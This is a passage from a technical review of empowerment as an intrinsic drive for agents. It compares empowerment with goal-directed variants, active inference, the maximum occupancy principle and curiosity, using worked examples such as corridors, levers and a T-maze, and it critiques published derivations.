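Jung and colleagues compare an agent driven only by empowerment to a goalkeeper who stands in the centre of the goal before a penalty because the ball could go either way. In a maze, the state with the highest empowerment is roughly the one with the shortest average distance to a randomly chosen destination. This is the right place to wait for instructions, but an agent that never receives any has no reason to leave.

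The drive also differs from curiosity. Belikov notes that an agent can stay in a fairly small area as long as it can switch between many states there. The greedy rule can also trap it on a local peak, where every available step lowers its empowerment even though a much better place is a few steps away. In the block world, random sampling sometimes produced a lucky estimate that moved an agent off such a peak. Even so, most agents built islands in the spreading lava, even though tunnels offered more options and so higher empowerment.

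### Adding a task

The junction agent would enter a room if it had a reason to. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, add one by restricting which action sequences count. Each sequence a has an action-value Q(s,a), the total reward the agent can expect if it carries out the sequence and then acts as well as possible. Goal-directed empowerment is the channel capacity over only those distributions whose average action-value reaches a chosen threshold:

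```
Emp_goal(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S' | s),   where E[Q(s,A)] ≥ threshold
```

S' is the state after the last action, since they assume that the agent can observe the whole state.

Suppose the corridor agent is in the middle, its goal is to reach the right-hand end, and each step carries a penalty of 1. The total penalty is 2 if it goes right, 3 if it first stays still for a step, and 4 if it first moves one step left.

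| Threshold | Probabilities of right, stay, left | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| −3 or lower | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.58 bits |
| −2.5 | 62%, 27%, 12% | 1.30 bits |
| −2 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 bits |

At the strictest threshold, only the direct route is acceptable and the agent has no freedom left. Catenacci Volpi and Polani calculate such values with a version of the Blahut–Arimoto iteration that also weighs each sequence's action-value. They accept that staying empowered usually means giving up some reward, but argue that this is worthwhile where goals change often and unpredictably. Someone still has to choose the thresholds, which Catenacci Volpi and Polani set separately for each state.

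### Measuring along the path the agent will take

In all the greedy loops above, the agent measures empowerment with one distribution of actions and chooses what to do by a different rule. Chung and colleagues object to this split. With the linear-Gaussian approximation, the agent measures its control around the path it would follow by doing nothing, then acts in whichever direction increases the result. When a pole is in the middle of a swing, for example, the agent measures how much control it would have if it let the pole fall, even though it is about to drive the pole upwards.

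Their remedy is to use a single bell-shaped distribution over action sequences for both jobs. Its centre is the agent's current plan, and its spread sets how widely the agent probes around that plan. The agent generates many variations of the plan, calculates the empowerment around each, and shifts the plan towards those that score well. It carries out the first action and then replans. Engineers call this kind of loop model predictive control. An outside task can easily be added as an extra term in each plan's score.

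The probes now surround the path the agent intends to follow. Part of the distinction remains, because the agent still never carries out the small pushes it uses as probes. Empowerment becomes a property of a plan as well as a state.

Chung and colleagues tested the method on poles that start hanging down. The task reward was sparse because the agent received it only when the pole was within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of upright. Agents that pursued this reward alone failed on every machine, because none of the plans they sampled came close enough to earn any. The table shows how much of the time the pole was upright after the initial swing-up, first with empowerment alone and then with the task reward added. The columns are four standard methods of searching for plans.

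| Machine | Random shooting | Predictive sampling | Cross-entropy method | Path integral control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pole | 50% → 95% | 49% → 78% | 59% → 100% | 23% → 93% |
| Pole on a cart | 22% → 79% | 81% → 100% | 76% → 99% | 24% → 60% |
| Double pole | 0% → 0% | 0% → 86% | 3% → 46% | 0% → 0% |

In the combined score, empowerment had a weight of only 0.0001, which is enough to guide the agent when no reward is in reach but not enough to outweigh the reward once it is. The paper slightly overstates its result when it says the combination consistently outperforms empowerment alone, because two of the double-pole entries are zero in both cases. With empowerment alone, a simulated one-legged robot also recovered from a fall and settled into a crouch, which was more controllable than standing upright.

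### Several agents at once

Other agents make the results of an agent's actions less predictable. Shah and colleagues treat the other agents' actions as noise in each agent's channel. They adjust the agents' probing distributions in turn until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own distribution. Each agent then takes the action that most increases its own empowerment, assuming the others do nothing.

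They first joined the tips of two motorised pendulums with an elastic cord. Each agent sensed only its own angle. When one motor was much stronger, its agent usually swung upright and stayed there, and the cord held the weaker one down. When the motors were similar, both could end up upright, though each then generally had less empowerment than an agent that dominated its partner. The agents dominated or cooperated depending on the relative strength of their motors, though neither behaviour was a goal.

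In another version, the right-hand agent maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own. The left-hand agent then got upright in many more cases, including some where its motor was too weak to do so without help.

The second system was a flock of 125 agents moving at constant speed, each with a built-in tendency to turn the way its neighbours were heading. With that tendency alone, the agents all end up heading in the same direction, and each loses most of its influence over where it goes. When each agent also maximised its own empowerment, the flock divided into two streams moving in opposite directions. In a flock of 100 with one chosen leader, the other agents all maximised the leader's empowerment. These followers lined up with each other, and the leader moved against their direction.

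These patterns depend on what the agents can sense. Shah and colleagues gave each flock member a sensor for its own heading. They contrast their result with earlier work by Charlesworth and Turner, whose agents maximised the number of different views they could have of their neighbours. Those agents stayed together and flew in the same direction.

### How universal is the drive?

Jung and colleagues describe empowerment as a kind of "universal utility", and the formula is the same for a pole, a bicycle and a gymnast. A designer who uses it doesn't have to write a reward function but still chooses what goes into the formula, and those choices can determine the behaviour as much as a reward would.

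The block-world agents built bridges and staircases partly because their empowerment calculation counted only their own final position. Salge and colleagues expect that sensing nearby blocks would give the agents reasons to build other things. An agent's behavior also depends on its available actions, as the acrobot's "balance" action and the three block-world bodies show.

The horizon is harder to defend as a neutral choice, because Jung and colleagues already had an effect in mind. For each machine, they looked for the shortest horizon that would "achieve the desired effect". They also set the noise by trial and error. Too little noise makes every action seem to have a distinct result, so all states score near the maximum, while too much prevents the agent from telling the actions apart. Chung and colleagues found that their method was also highly sensitive to the horizon, and that a longer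 one did not always work better.

The choice of test also matters. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that all their machines have a survival-type task, in which the agent must stay where it still has control. An empowerment-driven agent would fail if the task were to hold the pole at a slant. They argue that a slanted pole is an unnatural thing to want when nobody has specified a goal. That is a reasonable defence of empowerment as a default, but most tasks people give machines are specific.

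The claim that empowerment is universal is more convincing for animals, whose sensors and limbs evolved without a designer. Salge and colleagues argue that a few general drives may be easier to evolve than a separate instinct for each situation, especially where the environment changes quickly.

An animal would still need a model of what its actions do. The block-world agents had an exact model from the start, but an agent that has to learn its model may mistake its own ignorance of a place for randomness in the place itself. Salge and colleagues warn that it will then avoid places it could have learned to control.

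## Is empowerment already part of active inference?

An active inference agent already plans using a model of what its actions do. If minimising expected free energy also maximised empowerment, a designer would not need to add empowerment as a separate drive. Some researchers argue that minimising one does maximise the other, at least in a special case. Their algebra is mostly correct, but the special case is narrower than it sounds, and a standard active inference agent can be indifferent to empowerment.

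### The special-case claim

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, write in an appendix that "empowerment is a special case of active inference, when we can ignore risk". By this they mean that all policies are equally risky. They start from generalised free energy, which scores the agent's whole set of beliefs about which policy it will follow:

```
Fgen = E[G(π)] − H(Π)
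```

Π is the policy, treated as another unknown, and E averages over the probabilities the agent gives its policies. Lower values are better, and the agent can achieve them by favouring policies with low expected free energy, but also by spreading probability over many policies. The best compromise gives each policy a probability that falls exponentially with its expected free energy, much as active inference agents already do.

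The derivation has four steps:

1. Write G as risk over hidden states plus ambiguity. Averaged over policies, ambiguity is H(O|S).
2. Multiply the ambiguity by a weight β, which equals 1 in standard active inference.
3. Choose β so that βH(O|S) equals H(Π|S), the uncertainty about which policy the agent followed when its final state is known.
4. Substitute H(Π|S) for the weighted ambiguity.

```
Fgen = E[risk] + β H(O|S) − H(Π)
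     = E[risk] + H(Π|S) − H(Π)
     = E[risk] − I(Π;S)
```

Friston and colleagues call the last term empowerment. If every policy has the same risk, the agent can lower the total only by raising the mutual information between its policies and the states they lead to. They interpret this as keeping options open by avoiding situations with only one escape route.

The next line of the appendix contains a sign error. It gives empowerment as H(Π) minus the average of β ln P(o|s). That average is negative or zero, so the printed formula makes empowerment rise with ambiguity. The definition of β requires a plus sign, which also agrees with Friston and colleagues' statement that high empowerment goes with low ambiguity.

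The final term differs from the original definition of empowerment in two ways. It measures influence over hidden states, as some other versions of empowerment do, instead of influence over observations. It also uses the probabilities the agent gives its policies instead of the distribution that maximises this influence. The second difference disappears when all policies carry equal risk, because minimising the weighted free energy then finds the maximum.

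An agent with no preferences can still face more risk from one action than another, though. In the earlier example, the sticky lever starts down and rises only half the time when the agent presses "up". If the agent can see the lever perfectly and has no preference between the two positions, pressing "down" has a risk of 1 bit. Pressing "up" has a risk of 0, because its outcomes are split evenly, as the agent's preferences are. The two buttons are equally risky, at 0.32 bits each, only if the agent's preferences give the lower position a probability of 80%, which is how often the lever ends up down under the action distribution that achieves capacity. So the special case requires preferences that fit the channel, and an indifferent agent may not have them.

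### Kiefer's derivation

Kiefer supports the link with two arguments. In the shorter one, an agent has no preferences about what it observes, so its expected free energy reduces to negative information gain. Minimising this maximises the mutual information between hidden states and observations. Kiefer adds that an agent choosing its actions in effect chooses how the hidden states change, and presents the result as equivalent to the empowerment objective.

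The longer argument treats empowerment itself as a problem of inference. It starts from an expression that appears in both the preprint and the published article:

```
I(Π;O) = H(Π) − H(O|Π)      as printed
```

This mixes the two standard forms, H(O) − H(O|Π) and H(Π) − H(Π|O), which Kiefer gives in general notation earlier in the paper. The printed version is right only when policies and observations have the same entropy. For an agent with a single policy whose result is a fair coin toss, it gives −1 bit, which is impossible.

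Kiefer then reverses the sign so that the expression resembles a free energy, and expands H(O|Π) into ambiguity plus the entropy of the final state under each policy. This expansion omits the uncertainty about the state that remains after the agent sees the observation. The result is ambiguity minus I(Π;S), and Kiefer concludes from it that empowerment alone produces two drives, one to reduce ambiguity and one to gain control.

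With both steps corrected, the formula is

```
I(Π;O) = H(O)  −  H(O|S)  −  I(S;O|Π)
        variety   ambiguity   information gain
```

The last term is the information gain from expected free energy, averaged over policies. Kiefer's conclusion about ambiguity still holds, since unclear observations reduce the agent's influence over what it observes. The conclusion about control holds in a weaker form. An agent with no control over hidden states has none over observations, because an observation cannot contain more information about the policy than the hidden state does. But the variety of observations replaces the variety of policies.

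Information gain also has the opposite sign in empowerment to its sign in expected free energy. Part of what an observation reveals about the hidden state already follows from the agent's choice of policy, and the rest is what the agent still had to find out. Empowerment depends on the first part and information gain is the second, so if the total stays the same, more of one means less of the other.

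Kiefer stresses in the published article that preferences can make an active inference agent act very differently from one that maximises empowerment, because an agent that commits to a goal stops keeping its options open. The difference remains even when the agent has no preferences.

### The coin and the room

Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup and the agent has only one policy, which is to lift the cup and look. It will learn which side is up, so its information gain is 1 bit. Its empowerment is 0, because it has no choice to make and cannot affect the coin. (If it could also leave the cup in place, its empowerment would be 1 bit, since seeing a cup differs from seeing a coin. It would control whether it sees the coin, but not which side is up.)

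Now suppose the agent knows a room completely and can observe it perfectly, and four policies lead to four different places in it. The agent can predict exactly what it will see under each policy, so the information gain is 0 for all four. Its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

An agent that minimised expected free energy and had no preference among the places would be indifferent between all four policies. It would also have no reason to avoid a corner where every policy left it in the same place, even though its empowerment there would be 0.

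In the shorter argument, Kiefer therefore equates two different quantities. Information gain concerns the link between hidden states and observations under a particular policy, while empowerment concerns the link between policies and observations across all policies.

Even the reading of expected free energy as information gain holds only under certain conditions. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, considers an agent whose approximate beliefs match the exact Bayesian ones. If the model's own predictions for a policy replace separate preferences, expected free energy equals the entropy of the observations minus the information gain. If the policy also fully determines the observations, this entropy is zero, and minimising expected free energy is equivalent to maximising information gain.

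The equivalence is correct but trivial, because information gain is zero for every policy when the agent can predict its observations with certainty. Kiefer's condition, that the agent has no preferences about observations, is more useful because observations can still be informative. When outcomes are uncertain and the agent does have preferences, expected free energy and information gain can favour different policies.

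Schneider's master's thesis, *Active Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (2021), questions whether information-seeking follows from active inference. Schneider argues that the information term comes from an assumption that rarely holds, and that agents derived without this assumption do not seek information. In a small test environment, only the agents that made the assumption sought information. Schneider still found the term useful for simulated robots whose tasks gave little feedback, which supports including it in a robot's objective whether or not the theory requires it.

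### Does policy entropy close the gap?

Generalised free energy includes the entropy of the agent's policies, H(Π), but expected free energy does not. In the four-place room, if the agent has no preference among the places, this entropy is 2 bits, the same as its empowerment. The two are no longer equal when two policies lead to the same place.

Suppose the agent has two policies and there are two places. In one version the policies lead to different places, and in the other both lead to the left-hand place. The table compares these versions with the two earlier cases, with all values in bits. In all four, the agent has equal preferences, its available policies are equally probable, and observation is perfect.

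| Case | Information gain | Policy entropy | Generalised free energy | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, reveals a coin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four policies, four places | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Two policies, two places | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two policies, one place | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Generalised free energy is 0 in every row, while empowerment varies from 0 to 2 bits. In the last row, the agent gets credit for having two policies even though they do the same thing. Rearranging the standard formula, with β at 1, shows why:

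```
Fgen = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] + H(O|S) − H(Π|S)
```

Q(s) is the distribution over final states when the agent picks a policy according to its current probabilities. The last term rewards uncertainty about which policy led to a given state. Empowerment subtracts that same uncertainty, because it counts only choices that someone could infer from their effects.

A different β can correct the ranking. If the agent's sensor is wrong one time in ten, ambiguity is 0.47 bits. The formula for β then gives 0 when the two policies lead to different places and 2.13 when they lead to the same place. Generalised free energy is therefore 0 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second, so the case with more control correctly ranks higher. But finding each β requires calculating H(Π|S), and subtracting that from H(Π) already gives the mutual information. And if the sensor is perfect, no β works when both policies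 lead to the same place, because ambiguity is zero and multiplying it by β can't give the required 1 bit.

This choice of β also reduces the entire expression to D[Q(s)‖P(s)], the divergence between the predicted and preferred final states, because average risk contains the same mutual information that the empowerment term subtracts. When every policy is equally risky, the agent can reduce the divergence only by raising the mutual information, so the special-case claim holds. When risks differ, raising the mutual information increases average risk by the same amount that the empowerment term subtracts.

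Two remarks in the same appendix are consistent with this. Friston and colleagues note that at steady state, when the predicted distribution has reached the preferred one, risk equals the mutual information between policies and hidden states. They also list independence between policies and outcomes as one result of minimising the standard version, and independence means that the mutual information between the two is zero.

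They associate a positive β with living things, since an animal's current location does not reveal how it got there. But for a given policy entropy, greater uncertainty about the path taken lowers empowerment.

#### Policies and states

An agent can calculate the expected free energy of one policy without considering any others, whereas the empowerment of a state depends on how the outcomes of different policies compare. An agent could try to connect the two by giving each state the lowest generalised free energy achievable from there, then moving to states where that value is low.

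This does not work in the five-cell corridor. With a two-step horizon, the agent has the same nine action sequences in every cell. If it has no preference among the cells, each sequence has an expected free energy of 2.32 bits, and the lowest generalised free energy is the same everywhere, so an agent that followed it would wander. Empowerment counts only distinct destinations, so it is highest in the middle, and an agent driven by it walks there.

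### Replacing the objective

*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) proposes keeping active inference's method of forming beliefs and choosing actions but replacing expected free energy with another objective. They note that the active inference literature often describes the objective as following from the same principle as the inference, which suggests that no other objective would be compatible. To test this, they separate the theory into its components.

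The agent uses its past observations and actions to form beliefs about future observations, environment states and the model's parameters under each possible sequence of actions. It can calculate these beliefs exactly or approximate them. A function then gives each action sequence a value based on these beliefs, and sequences with higher values receive a higher probability. This function can be replaced with another. Using expected free energy reproduces the scores in an earlier active inference paper by Friston and colleagues.

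The version for empowerment splits the future into two parts. The agent considers an initial sequence of actions, predicts where it will lead, and calculates empowerment for the steps that follow:

```
value(a₁ … aₖ) = max over p(later actions) of I(later actions ; final observation | a₁ … aₖ)
```

This turns a score for states into a score for policies, as the greedy agents did when they compared the states they could move to next. The agent has to predict further ahead than the actions it is scoring. To score three actions using four-step empowerment, for example, it has to predict seven steps ahead. It also calculates the channel from its own beliefs, whereas most of the original work on empowerment assumed that the agent knew the environment's dynamics.

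Biehl and colleagues leave preferences aside for most of the paper, but point out that a designer could add them to any of these objectives. An agent could then balance preferred outcomes against empowerment instead of against information gain. They also show how to fit other objectives into the full active inference scheme, in which a single minimisation produces both beliefs and action probabilities. They propose that future research compare the resulting behaviour.

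Their framework makes the relation between the two theories clearer than the special-case claim does. Both objectives are calculated from the same beliefs but measure different things. Empowerment is therefore compatible with active inference, but an agent pursues it only if a designer puts it in the objective.

### The maximum occupancy principle

Experiments comparing active inference with empowerment have included a third objective, the maximum occupancy principle, which Ramírez-Ruiz, Moreno-Bote and colleagues proposed. It rewards an agent for the variety of its future paths. As Kiefer sets it out, the value of a state is a discounted sum over all future steps:

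```
V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( w₁ H(action | state) + w₂ H(next state | state, action) ) ]
```

The discount γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of later steps. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much the agent values varied actions and unpredictable results, respectively. The original experiments set w₂ to zero by default, so the agents sought only varied actions.

Such an agent has no goal, but it can appear to have one if it can die. In the simulations, a dead agent has only one available action and so contributes no further entropy. The agent therefore looks for food to stay alive and keep acting in varied ways. If it could not die and had the same number of actions everywhere, every state would have the same value and it would move at random.

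Kiefer points out that a negative w₂ brings this objective closer to empowerment, since it rewards varied actions with predictable results. But with weights of 1 and −1, each step contributes H(action) − H(next state | action), the same mixture of formulas as in Kiefer's derivation. This expression gives 1 bit to an agent with two buttons that do the same thing, although its empowerment is 0. It approximates empowerment well only when different actions lead to different states.

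Kiefer also questions the treatment of death. The simulations represent death as a state in which nothing further happens, but a real organism's body decays and its entropy rises. Other things being equal, an agent seeking entropy should then find death attractive. It avoids death only because its designers have separated agent from environment and counted only variation in what the agent does. This objection applies to the principle as an account of living things, but it is less serious when the principle is used to build artificial agents, because designers have to define the available actions anyway.

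### Comparing the three in experiments

Moreno-Bote and Ramírez-Ruiz compared all three objectives on a toy problem in 2023. Kiefer reports that the maximum occupancy agents explored widely while still appearing to pursue goals, but objects that the agents could observe every state. Ambiguity was therefore zero and did not affect the active inference agent's choices. The agent also had no hidden states to infer, although beliefs about hidden states are central to the theory.

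*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) added hidden states in a new comparison. An agent moved around a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Each step used one unit of energy, and finding food restored 15, up to a maximum of 30. The agent died when its energy ran out. At each step, a full source had a 20% chance of emptying, and an empty one had a 20% chance of refilling.

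The agent always knew its position and energy but not which sources had food. At a source, its sensor reported accurately whether food was present. Everywhere else, the readings were no better than coin tosses. All three agents knew the correct probabilities. The active inference agent preferred all combinations of position and energy equally, except those in which it was dead.

The maximum occupancy agent often travelled between the two sources. When the active inference agent reliably chose its best-scoring action, it settled close to one source. The empowerment agent also went to one source and explored only the area nearby. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote describe the active inference and empowerment agents as qualitatively similar.

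#### How much the active inference agent explored

The active inference agent's behaviour depended heavily on a setting called the inverse temperature, which controls how strictly the agent follows its scores. At 0.5, its actions were quite random and it survived 539 steps on average. At settings up to 1, it visited both sources in 80–85% of episodes and covered about 22 of the 25 cells. At 10, it survived 4,883 steps on average but spent 99.8% of its time at a single source.

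To compare the agents more fairly, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote looked at a setting of 0.8, where the active inference agent lived about as long as the maximum occupancy agent and acted about as randomly.

| | Maximum occupancy | Active inference at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time at a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

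The maximum occupancy agent thus explored more and lived about as long. This result depends on where the uncertainty was in this grid. An active inference agent that stays at a source gains about 0.72 bits at every step, because the food there keeps changing and the sensor detects each change. Walking to the other source takes eight steps and yields at most 1 bit on arrival. Curiosity therefore gave the agent a reason to stay. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect the active inference agent to explore more broadly in environments where many places are uncertain.

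They also didn't use the active inference agent's stated preference for being dead, which was one in a million and implies a total penalty of about 1,382 for dying. They used a penalty of 100, equivalent to a preference of 0.37. With the higher penalty, the agent survived longer but explored even less. The lower penalty therefore can't explain why the active inference agent explored less than the maximum occupancy agent, but it does affect the comparison of lifespans.

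A second version of the task was meant to let the agent's visits affect how quickly food ran out. But with the probabilities Mylonas and Moreno-Bote list, a full source has a 20% chance of emptying whether or not the agent is there. As listed, this version is the same as the first, so it is not a separate test.

#### What the similarity shows

The empowerment agent had a practical reason to stay near one source, since it looked only five steps ahead and the other source was eight steps away. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote ruled out a ten-step horizon because it required too much computation. The other two agents planned with a discount factor of 0.99, which gave them an effective horizon of about 100 steps.

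The active inference agent stayed because the source gave it both energy and clear observations, so similar behaviour doesn't support the claim that one objective contains the other. A better test would put the clear sensor in a narrow dead end and make food available everywhere. An active inference agent with no preference among locations would have a reason to go in and read the sensor, while an empowerment agent would have a reason to stay in the open, where it could reach more places.

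## Does learning about the world raise an agent's empowerment?

An active inference agent seeks information even if it places no value on control. What it learns may still give it more control, since someone who knows which switch works a lamp can do more than someone who doesn't. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), including Friston and Polani, build on this idea in *Active Inference*. They argue that minimising free energy already increases empowerment, so a designer doesn't have to add empowerment as a separate objective.

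### Possible, believed and exercised control

Empowerment is the capacity of a channel, and an agent may be wrong about that channel. Wilson and colleagues call the capacity objective empowerment if it is calculated from the environment's true response to actions, and subjective empowerment if it is calculated from the agent's beliefs about that response. Researchers can calculate objective empowerment in a small simulation, where they know the true probabilities, but rarely in a large, complex environment. They can calculate subjective empowerment whenever the agent's model is explicit, as it is in active inference.

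The agent may also be unwilling to use all of its options. Potential empowerment, like the original definition, allows every distribution over actions, while actual empowerment allows only those that the agent's preferences leave open. In an example Wilson and colleagues borrow from Polani, a footballer with the ball has high potential empowerment over where it goes next. In front of an open goal, the player's actual empowerment is much smaller because the wish to score leaves only one option.

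The noisy lever from earlier has all four values. One time in five, it does the opposite of what the agent pressed. Suppose the agent believes the lever never fails, and presses "up" nine times in ten because it strongly prefers the lever up.

| | Potential (free choice) | Actual (presses "up" 90% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective (fails one time in five) | 0.28 bits | 0.10 bits |
| Subjective (never fails) | 1.00 bits | 0.47 bits |

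Ideally, Wilson and colleagues would measure what the agent can actually do, which they call true empowerment. That measure would have to correct for both wrong beliefs and restricted choices, and they have no working definition of it. Their experiment instead uses subjective potential empowerment.

### The T-maze

The experiment is a simplified version of a maze that computational psychiatrists often use. One arm contains cheese and the other a shock, with both arrangements equally likely. The agent can go left, right, or down to a cue that reads "Left" or "Right" to show where the cheese is. Once the agent enters an arm, it is trapped there and keeps getting the same observation whatever it does. The agent plans only one step ahead, so it can't choose the cue in order to get the cheese later.

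The table gives the probability of each observation after each action, in three situations.

| Situation | Action | Cheese | Shock | "Left" | "Right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Left | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| | Right | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| | Cue | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| After going right and finding cheese | Left | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Right | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Cue | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
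| After the cue reads "Right" | Left | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| | Right | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Cue | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At the start, left and right have identical rows, so they count as one action. The best distribution gives the cue a probability of one half and splits the other half between the arms in any proportion. All four observations are then equally likely, so their entropy is 2 bits. Chance accounts for 1 bit of that, so empowerment is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

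In the trap, every action is certain to lead to the same result, so empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. After the cue, each of the three actions is certain to lead to a different result, so empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. Wilson and colleagues describe agency as low in the trap, intermediate at the start and high after the cue.

Visiting the cue did not change the maze. If someone had told the agent at the start where the cheese was, its three actions would already have had three certain results, and its empowerment would have been 1.585 bits before it moved. The agent could always have gone to either arm, but learning where the cheese was let it choose between cheese and shock.

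This makes the word "objective" ambiguous. Wilson and colleagues set the agent's beliefs about its actions to the true probabilities, averaged over the two arrangements, so its objective and subjective empowerment are both 1 bit at the start. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) uses "objective" for a calculation based on the full state of the world and "subjective" for one based only on what the agent has sensed. In that sense, objective empowerment is 1.585 bits from the start, and the cue only raises subjective empowerment to the same value.

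### Why knowledge helps on average

The gain at the cue is an instance of a general inequality. Suppose the agent is about to learn some fact k, such as where the cheese is. Its present prediction for each action is an average of the predictions it would make after each possible finding, weighted by the probability of that finding. Channel capacity is a convex function of the channel, which means that the capacity of an average channel is never more than the average of the capacities:

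```
Emp[ Σ p(k) p(o|a,k) ]   ≤   Σ p(k) Emp[ p(o|a,k) ]
     before learning k         expected after learning k
```

Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, derives the result from this convexity. The argument has three steps:

1. Take the action distribution that is best before the agent learns k, and keep it fixed.
2. For a fixed action distribution, mutual information is convex in the channel, so averaging several channels can't produce more information than they carry on average. Knowing which channel applies therefore leaves the expected value the same or higher.
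3. Once the agent knows k, it can switch to whichever action distribution is best for that channel. This can only raise the value further.

Klyubin and colleagues give a simpler explanation, which is that an agent can ignore information that doesn't benefit it. According to Salge and colleagues, empowerment is lowest for an agent that knows nothing about the current state, highest for one that knows it completely, and in between for one with partial knowledge. The result also extends to some continuous channels. *Sharp moment-entropy inequalities and capacity bounds for log-concave distributions* (2018) contains a theorem that capacity is convex in the distribution of added noise, under any fixed limit on the inputs. So a robot with limited motor power doesn't lose empowerment, on average, by learning how noisy its surroundings are.

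#### A discovery can still be bad news

The inequality is about expected empowerment. Suppose a lever starts down, and the agent thinks it equally likely that the "up" button is connected or disconnected. It then makes the same predictions as for the sticky lever, which rises half the time, so its empowerment is 0.32 bits. Its empowerment rises to 1 bit if it learns that the button is connected, and falls to 0 if it learns that the button is disconnected. The average is 0.5 bits, which is more than 0.32, but the agent has an even chance of ending up with less empowerment than it had.

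The agent's beliefs also have to be calibrated, meaning the probabilities it gives to possible findings match how often they occur. The agent in the first table believed its lever never failed. When it learns the true failure rate, its subjective empowerment will fall from 1 bit to 0.28 bits, although its objective empowerment stays the same. An agent that could alter its own beliefs could raise its subjective empowerment without discovering anything.

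Finally, the agent must be able to learn k without using up time, moving somewhere worse or changing what its actions do.

#### How much a fact is worth

Some facts add nothing. Capdepuy works through a corridor of two cells, in which going left always ends in the left cell and going right always ends in the right one. The agent has 1 bit of empowerment whether or not it knows where it started. In a corridor of three cells, where the agent may be at either end with equal probability, the starting position matters:

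| Action | Left cell | Middle cell | Right cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Stay | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Right | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Each action rules out only one cell, so the agent has log₂ 3 − 1 ≈ 0.58 bits of empowerment. If it knew which end it was at, it would have 1 bit.

Learning other facts raises an agent's empowerment by more bits than the facts themselves contain. Suppose a console has two panels of 1,024 buttons each and a single row of 1,024 lamps. Only one panel is live. Each button on the live panel lights its own lamp, while any button on the dead panel lights a lamp at random. An agent that gives each panel an even chance of being live has about 4 bits of empowerment. Learning which panel is live gives the agent 1 bit of information and raises its empowerment to 10 bits.

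Capdepuy splits such a gain into two parts, which correspond to steps 2 and 3 above. If the agent keeps using both panels equally but knows which presses were live, it has 5 bits, because half of its presses still do nothing useful. This passive part of the gain, here just under 1 bit, cannot exceed the information the agent has acquired about the state. The other 5 bits come from using only the live panel. Capdepuy found no upper limit on the total gain.

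### Can curiosity replace an empowerment objective?

In the T-maze, a curious agent and an empowerment-driven agent both visit the cue first. Wilson and colleagues calculate an information gain of 1 bit for the cue and 0 for the arms, so an active inference agent with suitable preferences visits the cue, which also has the highest empowerment. They conclude that free-energy minimisation already yields accurate beliefs and preserves the agent's ability to form them.

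The second move is evidence against this conclusion. After reading the cue, the active inference agent goes to the cheese, which is in a trap, and its empowerment falls from 1.585 bits to 0. A greedy empowerment agent would stay at the cue and never eat. The two objectives lead to the same behaviour only until the active inference agent has learned what it needs to know. After that, minimising its own objective leads it to give up all its control.

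The figure of 0 for the arms is also questionable. Wilson and colleagues treat both arms as leading to the same hidden state, in which finding cheese or a shock is pure chance. But the cheese is already in one of the arms when the agent sets out. If the hidden state is the location of the cheese, an agent that goes right and finds it learns exactly as much as it would have at the cue. All three actions then have an information gain of 1 bit, yet one leads to maximal empowerment and the other two lead to none.

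With this choice of hidden state, an agent that plans one step ahead may not prefer the cue. If its log preference for a cue reading is halfway between its log preferences for cheese and for a shock, all three actions have the same expected free energy. The agent would need to dislike shocks more, or plan two steps ahead, to choose the cue reliably.

Wilson and colleagues report several limits themselves:

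- **Preferences.** An agent that prefers to see the same observation twice in a row enters an arm first and loses its empowerment. One that prefers cheese has zero actual empowerment, because it always visits the cue and then takes the cheese.
- **Beliefs.** They fixed the agent's beliefs about its actions by hand. The agent learned where the cheese was, but it already knew how the maze worked. Their hypothesis also covers learning the model's parameters, which the experiment doesn't test.
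- **Observations.** The standard version of the maze, in the software package pymdp, reports the agent's position (four values), its reward (three) and the context (two). This makes 24 distinct observations. The agent always sees where it has gone, so every action has a distinguishable result and empowerment is 1.585 bits from the start. Visiting the cue then adds nothing.

The last point matters most for the general claim, because the gain in the simplified maze depends on the agent being unable to tell left from right by looking. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only the observations the agent has preferences about. In the pymdp maze, only the reward would then count, and the values would return to 1 and 1.585 bits. This change would also make empowerment depend on the agent's preferences, although the original measure was meant to be independent of any task.

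The evidence from one small maze with three actions therefore suggests only that curiosity tends to raise an agent's empowerment as a side effect when the agent can learn easily and without getting trapped. The convexity of channel capacity explains why. This doesn't show that a designer who wants an agent to keep its options open can leave empowerment out of the objective.

### Does an agent need control in order to learn?

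Wilson and colleagues' converse claim, that an agent needs empowerment to gain any information, is too strong. The agent whose only policy was to lift the cup had no empowerment but learned 1 bit about the coin. Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, proves more generally that an agent whose actions have no effect can perfectly identify a hidden variable of any size if it sees the variable directly. Csaky also proves that an agent can have any amount of empowerment and learn nothing about what is hidden.

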